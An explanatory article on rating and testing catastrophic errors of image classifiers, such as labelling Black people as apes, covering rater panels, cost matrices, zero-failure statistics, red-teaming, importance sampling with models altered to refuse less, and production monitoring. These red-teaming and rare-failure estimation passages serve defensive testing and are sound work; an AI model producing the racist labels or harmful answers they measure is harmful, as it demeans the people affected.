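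Because judgements vary between groups, the developer has to split the cost matrix's single row for "person" into one row per group, at least for the labels on the list. If 60 of a system's 1,000 labels make the list and the developer distinguishes 30 groups of people, there are 1,800 pairs of group and label to rate, which is affordable. For *Whose View of Safety?*, researchers at Google paid each rater $22.50 to judge about 50 generated images, which took 37 minutes on average. The 637 raters whose answers they used gave about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 images, for about $14,300 in total. At the same rate, 1,800 pairs would cost about $26,000.

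### Choosing the raters

The easiest panel to assemble is the developer's own staff. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five researchers, most of them at Google, examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading classifier had made on 20,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection. They decided that 298 of these were correct or unclear, or that the ground truth was wrong, which left 378 real mistakes. They called a mistake "major" if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle, and "minor" if it was subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. They rated 155 of the 378 mistakes, about 41%, as major.

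This early severity review rated errors by how obvious they were, not by how much harm they could do. On its scale, mistaking a deadly mushroom for its edible lookalike would be a less serious error than mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle, which harms nobody. The researchers found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first. If that also holds for harmful errors, developers cannot count on general progress to remove the worst ones.

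Reviewers trained in a company's rules also have blind spots. Raters trained in safety policy had already reviewed the images in *Whose View of Safety?* before a more diverse panel did. The trained raters often passed images that the panel considered biased, but missed fewer sexual or violent ones. Their training may not be the cause, because the researchers had no information about these raters' backgrounds.

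The alternatives are the general public and the people whom the error would hurt. Their ratings differ only modestly. In the same data, when one Black and one White rater score an image for harm to themselves, the Black rater gives the higher score with 57% probability, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the figure is 55%. Ratings vary widely within each group, so one or two members cannot represent it.

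The gaps between groups are larger on particular images. The researchers simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of 450 images that might show bias, between 24 and 28 were likely to fail with a panel of Black, Latino or South Asian raters and pass with the comparison panel. That is only about 6%, but such cases are most of what a search for catastrophic errors is meant to find. They are probably less common than these figures suggest, because the researchers deliberately picked images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Chance-corrected agreement among all raters was only 0.24.

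People outside a group seem to know part of what its members feel. When the question changed from harm to oneself to harm to other people, the figure for Black and White raters fell from 57% to 53%. A developer who cannot recruit enough members of a group should therefore at least ask raters about harm to other people. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also repeated its comparison without the images that depicted the raters' own identity. Women's harm scores still differed significantly from men's, so seeing one's own group in a picture does not explain all of the difference.

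A panel balanced by sex, age and ethnicity may not include the people affected. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a generated image of "a person with schizophrenia". Three groups, including young Latino men, scored it 1 (mostly not harmful), while six others, including young Latina women, scored it 4 (completely harmful). The researchers sorted raters only by sex, age and ethnicity, so readers cannot tell from the scores what people with schizophrenia thought of the image.

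The last choice is whether to recruit raters from one country or several. Raters in different places, or even in the same place, may not agree on what a picture shows. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) had people in the United States, India and Canada check 10,668 pairs of images and plain labels such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" received two thirds of the votes. Contestants had searched for difficult pictures, so raters would agree more often on ordinary photos. The raters also judged whether the labels were correct, not how harmful they were. But raters who disagree about whether a photo shows a nurse may be judging different errors when they rate the severity of a model's mistake on that photo.

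All of Wang and colleagues' participants were in the United States, and an American panel is unlikely to list an insult that exists only in Tamil or Polish. A company that sells an app in twenty countries should therefore ask people in all twenty, though their ratings may also reflect local prejudices. Where homosexuality is taboo, raters might call it a grave error to label two male friends a "couple", and a company that applied their judgement everywhere would remove the label from photos of real couples. As with lipstick, someone has to read the raters' reasons before accepting the score.

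### Inferring prices from choices

A rating of 5 out of 5 places an error among the most severe, but it doesn't show how much worse the error is than a trivial one. The cost matrix requires that ratio, and people find it hard to say whether it is ten or ten thousand. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposed a way around this, called metric elicitation. A person only chooses which of two classifiers is better, and an algorithm works out the cost matrix that would explain the choices.

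Take four imaginary versions of a cancer test, each applied to the same 100 patients.

| Version | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 12 |
| D | 0 | 24 |

Suppose a doctor prefers C to B. She accepts six more false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, so she considers a missed cancer at least 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If she also prefers C to D, she refuses to accept 12 more false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, so she considers a missed cancer at most 12 times as bad. These two choices place her ratio between 6 and 12 without requiring her to state a number, and further choices between versions close to C would narrow the range.

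*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial of metric elicitation with real people. Ten volunteers compared versions of a breast cancer test that differed only in how high the probability of cancer had to be for a positive result. An algorithm searched for each person's preferred threshold, halving the range of possible thresholds after each round of four comparisons and stopping after five rounds. Six volunteers weighted a missed cancer as equal to 6 or 7 false alarms, two weighted it as equal to about 2, and two as equal to about 31. These inferred weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each volunteer's 15 further choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

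That last result is a good reason to prefer choices to direct questions, but the trial is weak support for using the method on catastrophic errors. The volunteers were all between 25 and 28 years old and had university degrees, and the researchers did not compare the method with a simpler one. With five rounds, the lowest threshold that the algorithm can return is 1/64, which means that the person considers one error 63 times as bad as the other. The trial therefore could not have measured a ratio of 10,000. That would take about 13 rounds, or 52 comparisons, and the person would have to weigh one grave error against thousands of trivial ones.

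*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method to many categories and to several groups of people, and suggests that ethicists might make the choices. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of unknown severity weights. At 20 questions each, 1,800 pairs would require 36,000 choices, so the method suits a few dozen of the worst pairs better than the whole list. Later work has added little evidence from real users. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds money and delays to the trade-off but tests its algorithm only on synthetic data.

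A related method can also identify people whose own choices are inconsistent. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) inferred how 80 evaluators weighted different criteria, using at most eight comparisons from each, and detected when no single set of weights could explain a person's choices. A developer could use the same check to decide whom to interview again before putting their severity judgements into a matrix.

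### Settling disagreements

Discussion can resolve some disagreements between raters. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel discussed every new prediction on which they were not unanimous, heard the minority's case, and then took a majority vote. In a number of cases, one reviewer had noticed evidence that changed the outcome. In another, reviewers identified the city in a picture from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and concluded that the classifier had been right to label a plain yellow car a taxi. Similarly, if only one severity rater knows that a word is a slur, discussion lets that rater explain it to the others, who would otherwise outvote them.

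People can still disagree about values no matter how much they discuss them. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), participants said which measures of performance and fairness mattered most in a job-matching system. Their preferences fell into five clusters, which differed mainly in whether people had specific preferences about fairness. Averaging preferences across such clusters may produce a compromise that no group would choose.

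Averages also depend on arbitrary choices, such as which quantity to average. Ali and colleagues' ten volunteers judged a missed cancer to be as bad as 10.6 false alarms, on average. Averaging their preferred thresholds instead, then converting the result to false alarms per missed cancer, gives 5.5. Both calculations are correct, but a hospital that used the first would tolerate about twice as many false alarms for each cancer it caught.

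For rare and grave harms, the main problem with averages is that they obscure the judgements of the people who know most. If 25 people rate the label "gorilla" on a photo of a Black person, and the three Black raters give it 5 while the other 22 give it 3, the average is 3.24. An error that all 25 rate as moderately bad, at 4, would rank above it.

Keeping the worst rating avoids this but adds noise. If each rater carelessly gives a 5 to one harmless pair in 50, 40% of harmless pairs will receive at least one 5 from a panel of 25. The developer's list of flagged pairs would soon be too long for anyone to take seriously.

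A compromise is to take the median rating within each group and keep the highest of those medians. With five groups of five raters, a false 5 would require at least three people in the same group to be careless about the same pair. At the same rate of carelessness, that would happen less than once in 1,800 pairs. The three Black raters in the example would also decide the score for "gorilla", although three is a small number to rely on. This rule would still give full weight to men's objections to lipstick, so the developer needs a final review in which a named person can overrule a score and must record the reason. That gives the reviewer considerable power, but others can challenge the decision, which is harder to do when an average hides the objection.

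### Recording the result

The results can go into a cost matrix or a list of forbidden pairs, each combining a true subject with a wrong label that the system must never give it. A developer might well keep both, using the list for the gravest errors and the matrix for the rest, though the entries in both are hypothetical.

| What the photo shows | Wrong label | Highest group median (1–5) | Main reason | Decision |
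|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black person | Gorilla | 5 | Racist slur | Forbidden |
| Gun | Umbrella | 5 | Public safety | Forbidden |
| Woman | Cow | 4 | Insult | Cost 1,000 |
| Man | Lipstick | 4 | "Unmanly" | Overruled: cost 1 |
| Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier | 1 | None | Cost 1 |

A list of forbidden pairs of true and predicted labels is easier to fill in because nobody has to choose between a penalty of 10,000 and one of a million. But a classifier hardly ever gives a probability of exactly zero, so a strict ban on labelling a person "gorilla" would rule out that label even on a clear photo of a gorilla. If the developer wants to keep the label, each forbidden pair needs a limit, such as allowing "gorilla" only when the probability that the photo shows a person is less than 1 in 100,000. Like any threshold, that limit implies a penalty for the error.

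The closest published work to such a list is SocialCrowd, which Zhang and colleagues built to reduce what they call the negative social impact of photo errors. They trained 100 classifiers and collected their mistakes on photos held back from training. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site then judged how harmful each mistake was, which social issue it raised, and how easy it was to confuse the two things in the photo. The researchers gathered about 22,000 answers for two photo collections and used another model to estimate the harm for pairs of categories that no worker had seen. They then sorted the pairs into high and low harm and trained a classifier to keep the high-harm pairs well apart.

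Five social scientists rated how acceptable it would be to confuse the two categories in each pair, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 5 (totally unacceptable), and a majority vote decided each pair's rating. Each severity figure below is the average rating of the mistakes a system still made.

| System | MiniImageNet: severity | MiniImageNet: accuracy | Cifar100: severity | Cifar100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
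| SocialCrowd | 2.06 | 74.9% | 2.30 | 82.5% |
| SocialCrowd without harm ratings | 2.94 | 66.7% | 3.02 | 80.1% |
| DeepEKL, an earlier method that weights errors | 2.74 | 68.3% | 2.44 | 78.5% |
| VGG16, an ordinary classifier | 3.06 | 70.9% | 3.44 | 84.1% |

The harm ratings clearly helped, since severity rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points without them. They did not reduce accuracy much, although VGG16 was more accurate on Cifar100, contrary to the paper's summary. Most of the benefit came from the first 60% of the crowd's answers, so a smaller budget might have been enough.

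The test provides weaker evidence about catastrophic errors. An average severity of 2.06 could include a few mistakes rated 5, and the paper does not report how many there were. The workers came from the general public, without regard to race, sex or age, and the categories did not distinguish people by race, so the system could not have learned that labelling a person "gorilla" is worse for some people than for others. The workers also saw only mistakes that at least one of the 100 classifiers had made. A model predicted the scores for pairs that none of the classifiers had confused, including any that would be terrible mistakes.

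## Testing for catastrophic errors before release

A developer with a list of forbidden pairs can run the system on photos of the people in those pairs and check whether a forbidden label ever appears. If none does, the system may still make such errors too rarely for the test to catch, so testing for rare errors requires a very large number of photos.

### How much a clean result proves

Let p be the chance that the system gives a forbidden label to a relevant photo, meaning one that shows somebody the label would harm. If the photos are independent of one another, the chance of testing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to small medical trials, derives it from the equation

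(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise treat a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

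The imaginary photo system from earlier labelled 10 of 40,000 photos of Black people as gorillas, a rate of 1 in 4,000. A developer who tested it on 1,000 such photos would have a 78% chance of seeing no such error. Ruling out a rate that high takes 12,000 photos of Black people without an error, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million. Only 4% of that system's photos showed Black people, so a random sample would need 75 million photos to include 3 million of them. Even then, a system with a true rate of exactly one in a million would make about 1,000 of these errors if it labelled a billion photos of Black people.

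Developers of language models often report a failure rate of zero when a test finds no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a safety study that reported no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 930.

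One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Measuring a rate precisely takes far more data than bounding it. For systems that match faces or fingerprints, *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) recommends dividing 370 by the error rate to get the number of comparisons needed to estimate that rate to within 10% of its true value. For an error rate of one in a million, that is 370 million comparisons.

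The limit holds only if the developer did not tune the system on the same test. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, studied software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Catching all 60 minors in a test supports the claim that the software catches at least 95% of minors, and catching all 1,500 in a larger test supports a claim of 99.8%. But the researchers set the age threshold after the test, just high enough to stop every minor in it, and they warn that this can make the software look too reliable. A photo service that raised its confidence threshold until no forbidden labels remained in the test would have the same problem, and would need to be tested again on new photos.

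### Why 80 photos of one person are not 80 tests

Jacky Alciné's app mislabelled more than 80 photos, all of the same friend. If software fails on one photo of a person, it is more likely to fail on another photo of the same person, because both show the same face, often with the same camera and lighting. So the photos in a test are not independent unless each shows a different person.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. Suppose a test has m photos of each person, and the correlation between the results for any two photos of the same person is ρ. The variance of the measured failure rate is then larger than it would be with independent photos by a factor of

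1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 80 photos per person and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.5 = 40.5. Three million photos then provide as much information as about 74,000 independent ones (3,000,000 / 40.5). After a test with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 1 in 25,000, not one in a million.

Adding more photos of the same people hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, two photos of one person provide as much information as 1.33 independent photos, 80 provide as much as 1.98, and the total never reaches 2 however many are added. The 3 million photos in the example show only 37,500 people, and the developer would learn far more by adding one photo each of 37,500 new people.

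The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and developers cannot check it using a test with no failures, because they cannot see whether failures cluster. A cautious developer can avoid the problem by counting people instead of photos. If none of 37,500 people receives a forbidden label on any of their 80 photos, the rule of three implies that at most about 1 person in 12,500 would receive one across 80 photos.

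In face matching, dependence is harder to avoid. A test with 1,000 people yields 499,500 possible pairs, but each person appears in 999 of them. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found that intervals that ignore this overlap miss the true rate too often when errors are fairly common. The bootstrap, a popular remedy, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing samples from the test data, but several versions failed when wrongful rejections were rare. For example, if the test data contain no failures, neither will any redrawn sample, so the interval shrinks to zero.

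### Test sets built around the forbidden pairs

Few developers can collect photos of 3 million different people. The easiest way to reduce that number is to test the forbidden pairs directly, since some failures turn out to be common.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports a test for catastrophic errors at OpenAI. CLIP is a model that sorts images into whatever categories a user types in. The researchers gave it 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by race, sex and age, and 14 descriptions of race and sex. They added the labels "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and three labels about crime. CLIP chose one of the four non-human labels for 4.9% of all photos and 14.4% of photos of Black people. No other group's rate reached 8%. At 14.4%, a test on 20 photos of different Black people would have a better than 95% chance of showing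 the error at least once.

These rates depend on the list of labels as well as on the model. CLIP gave a non-human or crime label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19, but the figure fell to 14.7% when the researchers added the label "child". A developer therefore has to test the exact list that users will get. If one model passes, the next may still fail, even if it was trained on more data. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that models' dehumanising classification of Black people became worse as their training sets grew.

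The developer also doesn't need to check every photo, because for a forbidden pair, only photos that receive the forbidden label can be failures. In the imaginary system, 1,055 of a million photos received the label "gorilla", and a few people could look through those in a day and find all ten errors. The developer would still need to know roughly how many of the million photos showed Black people, but could estimate that from a small random sample.

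Testing difficult photos can also reduce the number of photos needed. Suppose that dark or blurred pictures make up 1% of all relevant photos but account for half the failures. If the overall failure rate were one in a million, the rate among difficult photos would be 1 in 20,000, and testing 60,000 of them without a failure would be enough to rule it out. But a developer who has never seen the failure has little basis for estimating what share of failures occur in difficult photos. If the share is only a tenth, the same result rules out only overall rates above 5 in a million.

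### Pairs of images

Testers can also make a copy of a photo that differs only in skin tone. The background, clothes and pose stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference in the output. The watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch has tested Google's software with a few such images.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale and edited whole faces. They took 48 real photos of people in six occupations, including doctors, cooks and lawyers, and used an image generator to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two sexes. Five models then compared the versions. When asked who earned more, the models tended to choose the men and often ranked the Black women low. When asked whom a user would feel safer approaching, they tended to choose the women.

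Pairs are very good at showing that a difference in treatment is systematic. If five pairs fail only in the darker version and none fail only in the lighter one, there is a 1 in 32 probability of getting that result by chance. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) used altered images to show that models named people's occupations about 6% less accurately when the people appeared Black than when they appeared white.

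Pairs are much weaker for detecting rare errors. Chen and colleagues' 480 images come from only 48 photos, and a test with no failures on 48 independent photos rules out only failure rates above 6%. The editing can also introduce faults. In a quality check, 97.9% of the images showed the intended race and sex, which is accurate enough to measure broad tendencies but not to interpret one failure in 10,000.

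Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing labels. Suppose a model gives "gorilla" a probability of 1 in 10 million for the lighter version of a photo and 1 in 10,000 for the darker one. Neither version gets the label, so a developer who looked only at labels would record two passes, even though the change in skin tone made "gorilla" a thousand times more probable.

### Deliberate search and replayed use

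Testers can deliberately search for failures, for example by changing the light, angle and crop of a photo until the model gives it a forbidden label. Developers call this red-teaming. If an error is unacceptable in even a few cases, one realistic example is enough reason to delay a release.

But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search shows where and how a model fails without showing how probable such a failure is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs. The rule of three does not apply to a search that found nothing, because the testers did not pick their cases at random.

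Eshra and colleagues try to estimate the failure rate by searching in stages. They begin with random inputs, keep those with the worst results, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, and after three stages 20% of the remaining inputs cause a failure, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often language models produce extremely long answers. However, they constructed their prompts artificially and caution that the results don't estimate how often the failure would occur in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea within a single answer, shifting computation towards half-written answers that look likely to end badly.

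The method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) has the strength of drawing on real use. The company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about 10. A photo service could likewise run a new classifier on photos from users who consent.

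OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. The company therefore continues to use red-teaming for the rarest risks.

### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, testers deliberately make failures common and then correct for having done so. They draw outputs from a substitute model that fails more often, and give each failure a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the substitute. The estimated failure rate is

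(1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of outputs, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of output xᵢ under the real model and the substitute, and h(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 outputs from the substitute are failures, and each is 1,000 times less probable under the real model. The estimated failure rate of the real model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Testing the real model directly would take about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

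*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models that refuse harmful requests. The method is needed because a small test can miss rare harmful answers. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer to each of 313 requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but 74% produced at least one when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each. The researchers made substitute models by altering the original model's internal activity so that it refused less often. With these substitutes, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from direct sampling.

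The method needs access to the model's internals and a reliable way to recognise harm. It also fails if the substitute rarely produces some of the real model's kinds of failure, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If half the real failures are of a kind that the substitute almost never produces, most estimates will be about half the true rate, and occasionally one will be far too high. A related method searches over inputs instead of outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this method often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, and so estimates their rate as zero. Such an estimate is as falsely reassuring as a clean test and takes much more work to produce.

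A photo classifier normally gives the same photo the same label every time, so its errors are rare because few photos trigger them, not because its outputs vary randomly. Testers would therefore sample some photos more heavily than others. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) proposes importance sampling for measuring how well classifiers handle rare categories. This method is most useful when the classifier gives a forbidden label such as "umbrella" to too many photos for people to check them all.

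### Extrapolation from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the near misses in a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. For each prompt they measure the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful answer, even if the answer never appears. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers extend the line to estimate the highest probability they would find among many more prompts.

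The same calculation would work for a photo label. Suppose the highest probability of "gorilla" is typically 1 in 10,000 in a sample of 100 photos of Black people and 1 in 100 in a sample of 1,000. −ln p halves with this tenfold increase in photos, and if the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with each further tenfold increase.

| Photos of Black people | Highest probability of "gorilla" | Basis |
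|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | Forecast |

The forecast passes 50% at about 540,000 photos, so a service with millions of users should expect the label to appear. The rule of three, applied to the same 1,000 clean photos, could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 333. But a single photo can change the forecast substantially. If the highest probability among the first 100 photos had been 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would have passed 50% at 2.4 million photos.

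To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and germs. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts are therefore usually informative, but a developer cannot tell in advance which ones will be useless.

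The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error, though a simpler statistical model made it 72% of the time. Most of the experiments also predicted the probability of one exact sentence, although many other sentences would have been just as harmful. A smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword also gave accurate forecasts. The researchers did not test what happens when real use differs from the test prompts. That difference is the main worry for photos. If concert lighting causes the failures and the test contains no concerts, the near misses in the test will give the wrong trend for forecasting them.

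Later work has made it possible to measure the probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues estimated them by importance sampling for 7,725 reworded requests, and the results for 30% of the requests predicted the worst cases among the rest well. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one version of each request, or one photo of each scene, could easily miss a version that causes a dangerous error.

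Reichherzer and colleagues start from two versions of a model, from before and after safety training. They reverse the effect of the training and push further in the same direction until the failure is common, measure its rate there, and extrapolate back. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They needed to check only around 1,000 outputs to estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. This is the most accurate of the extrapolation methods, but it requires both versions of the model and a failure that the training was meant to suppress. It would not have worked for Google's 2015 classifier, which had never been trained to avoid the gorilla label.

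All these forecasts are for language models, and their accuracy for photo labels is unknown. A forecast that the label will appear within a million photos is still a good reason to hold a release, but a forecast that it will not appear within a billion is weak evidence of safety.

### Two tests at Google

The former employees complained that too few staff had tried Google Photos before its release. The New York Times reports that a similar recognition error occurred years later with the company's Nest home-security camera. According to one person who worked at Google at the time, internal testing showed that the camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company rushed to fix this before customers had the product.

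If both accounts are right, testing on staff can catch this kind of error when it is common enough. Suppose that 1 in 100 Black users would have found the gorilla label in their own photos. By the rule of three, Google would have needed about 300 Black testers for a 95% chance that at least one of them saw it. If only 1 tester in 50 was Black, that would have meant 15,000 testers, so recruiting more Black testers would have helped much more than adding testers in general. After Google's image generator caused a different racial controversy, Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, made a related criticism in an NPR report carried by WKYU (2024). He said that the company tests its products extensively, but on its own staff.

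The Nest case is weak evidence because it rests on one anonymous source who gave no numbers. The camera may also have been easier to test, because confusing people with animals was a known fault. *Ask a Techspert* (Grippi, 2021), a post on Google's blog, quotes a Nest engineer who says that the camera could mistake a crawling child for an animal, and that the team was working on larger training sets with more varied skin tones. Testers can look for a fault they know about, but according to Yonatan Zunger, Google also knew in 2015 that its photo software had confused people with dogs and seals.

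### What a release report should state

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim that a drug caused no serious harm by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Developers should answer the same questions for each forbidden pair in their release reports. They should name the errors that the testers looked for, and give the number of people and images in each group and the upper limit on each failure rate. Drug researchers can also calculate separate limits for each group, because the rule of three applies to age and gender subgroups in drug trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

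The following rows from a hypothetical report assume two photos per person and a correlation of 0.5, which gives a design effect of 1.5.

| Error | People | Photos | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black person labelled as any ape | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Woman labelled "cow" | 12,000 | 24,000 | 2 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Gun labelled "umbrella" | None (900 different guns) | 900 | 0 | 1 in 300 |

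The developer should state the assumed correlation, because readers cannot check the limits without it. The report should describe any deliberate search for errors separately, including what the testers tried and found, because those cases do not belong in the totals.

Reporting limits for many groups requires a further correction, because each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. In a report on 30 groups, one or two could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 30 together, the developer has to replace 3/n with ln(30 / 0.05) / n, or about 6.4/n. Adding forbidden labels doesn't require this correction if the testers count any forbidden label as a failure, because one limit then covers all the labels for that group.

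Finally, the report should convert each limit into a number of errors at the expected scale of use. If the service expects to label a billion photos of Black people, the clean result in the table's first row is compatible with about 370,000 ape labels. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. A developer who finds 370,000 unacceptable has to test the system on many more people or release the product without the label.

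## Statistical monitoring of a system in use

A popular photo service soon labels more pictures than its developer could test, so some errors first appear after release. Statistical monitoring is meant to detect them by regularly measuring the deployed system's outputs. It works well for faults that shift an average, but a catastrophic error can occur many times without doing so, so the developer has to decide in advance which catastrophic errors to look for.

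### From a logged output to an alarm

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on the subject, including 39 websites of monitoring tools, and divided the work into six stages. In a photo service, they might look like this:

1. **Define.** Engineers choose a quantity to track, such as the number of photos labelled "gorilla", and measure its normal level. Suppose that the service handles a million photos a week and that 1,000 of them normally get this label.
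2. **Observe.** The service logs each photo's label, its probability, the time and the version of the model.
3. **Detect.** A program compares each week's count with the normal level. Chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32, its square root. A common rule allows three times that, so a count below 905 or above 1,095 raises an alarm.
4. **Notify.** The program sends an alert or updates a dashboard.
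5. **Analyse.** An engineer reads the logs and looks for the cause.
6. **Respond.** The company repairs the data, restores an older model or blocks the output.

This monitor would catch an update that doubled the number of gorilla labels, but it would have missed Jacky Alciné's 80 or so photos because they would have raised the count only to about 1,080, which is within the limits.

Most of the detection methods that Naveed and colleagues found work on totals like this one. The most prominent are fixed limits on a measured quantity, distances between current and earlier data (which measure what engineers call drift), hand-written rules, and language models that judge outputs. Methods that look for problems within a slice, a subset of cases that share a feature, receive less attention. The sources also describe engineers reading logs after an alarm far more often than examining a slice.

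The review covers what researchers and vendors describe, so it cannot show how often companies monitor slices. It also found little evidence that monitoring works. Of 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production.

### Ten thousand checks a week

People can look at the outputs themselves to find errors that do not shift a count. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 random photos a week, and the service labels a person as a gorilla once in a million photos. The reviewers would see one case every 100 weeks on average. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 weeks, almost six years, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

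Reviewers can search much faster if they know which error they are looking for. Suppose that in every million photos, the system labels 1,000 as primates, and one of those actually shows a person. A face detector finds a face in 100 of the 1,000, mostly because zoo visitors are in the picture or because an ape's face resembles a human one. If the detector also works on the mislabelled person, the error is among those 100 photos, and reviewers can find it without checking the full million.

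| Photos that reviewers check | Number per million | Share that are true cases | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 10,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photos | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 weeks |
| Primate label | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | A day and a half |
| Primate label and a detected face | 100 | 1 in 100 | 300 | About an hour |

Reviewers know which photos to pull out only if someone has already judged the error severe and put it on a list of forbidden pairs of object and label. Each pair needs its own filter, and for a gun labelled "umbrella", filtering by the label alone narrows the search very little.

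Filtering reduces the number of photos that people check, but the service still has to process about three million photos to fill the queue. A large service can do that quickly. A hospital that runs 30,000 scans a year through a classifier would need a century to accumulate three million, no matter how good its filter is.

The face detector may also miss people whom the classifier mistakes for apes, because a dark or blurred photo may cause both errors. Yonatan Zunger's 2015 tweet about photos in which Google's software had not recognised a face suggests that this can happen. If the detector finds only one in five of the mislabelled people, about 1 in 500 photos in the queue is a true case, and reviewers have a 55% chance of checking 300 photos without seeing one. If it finds none of them, the queue will contain no true cases, and reviewers will be unable to distinguish the system from one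 that never makes the error.

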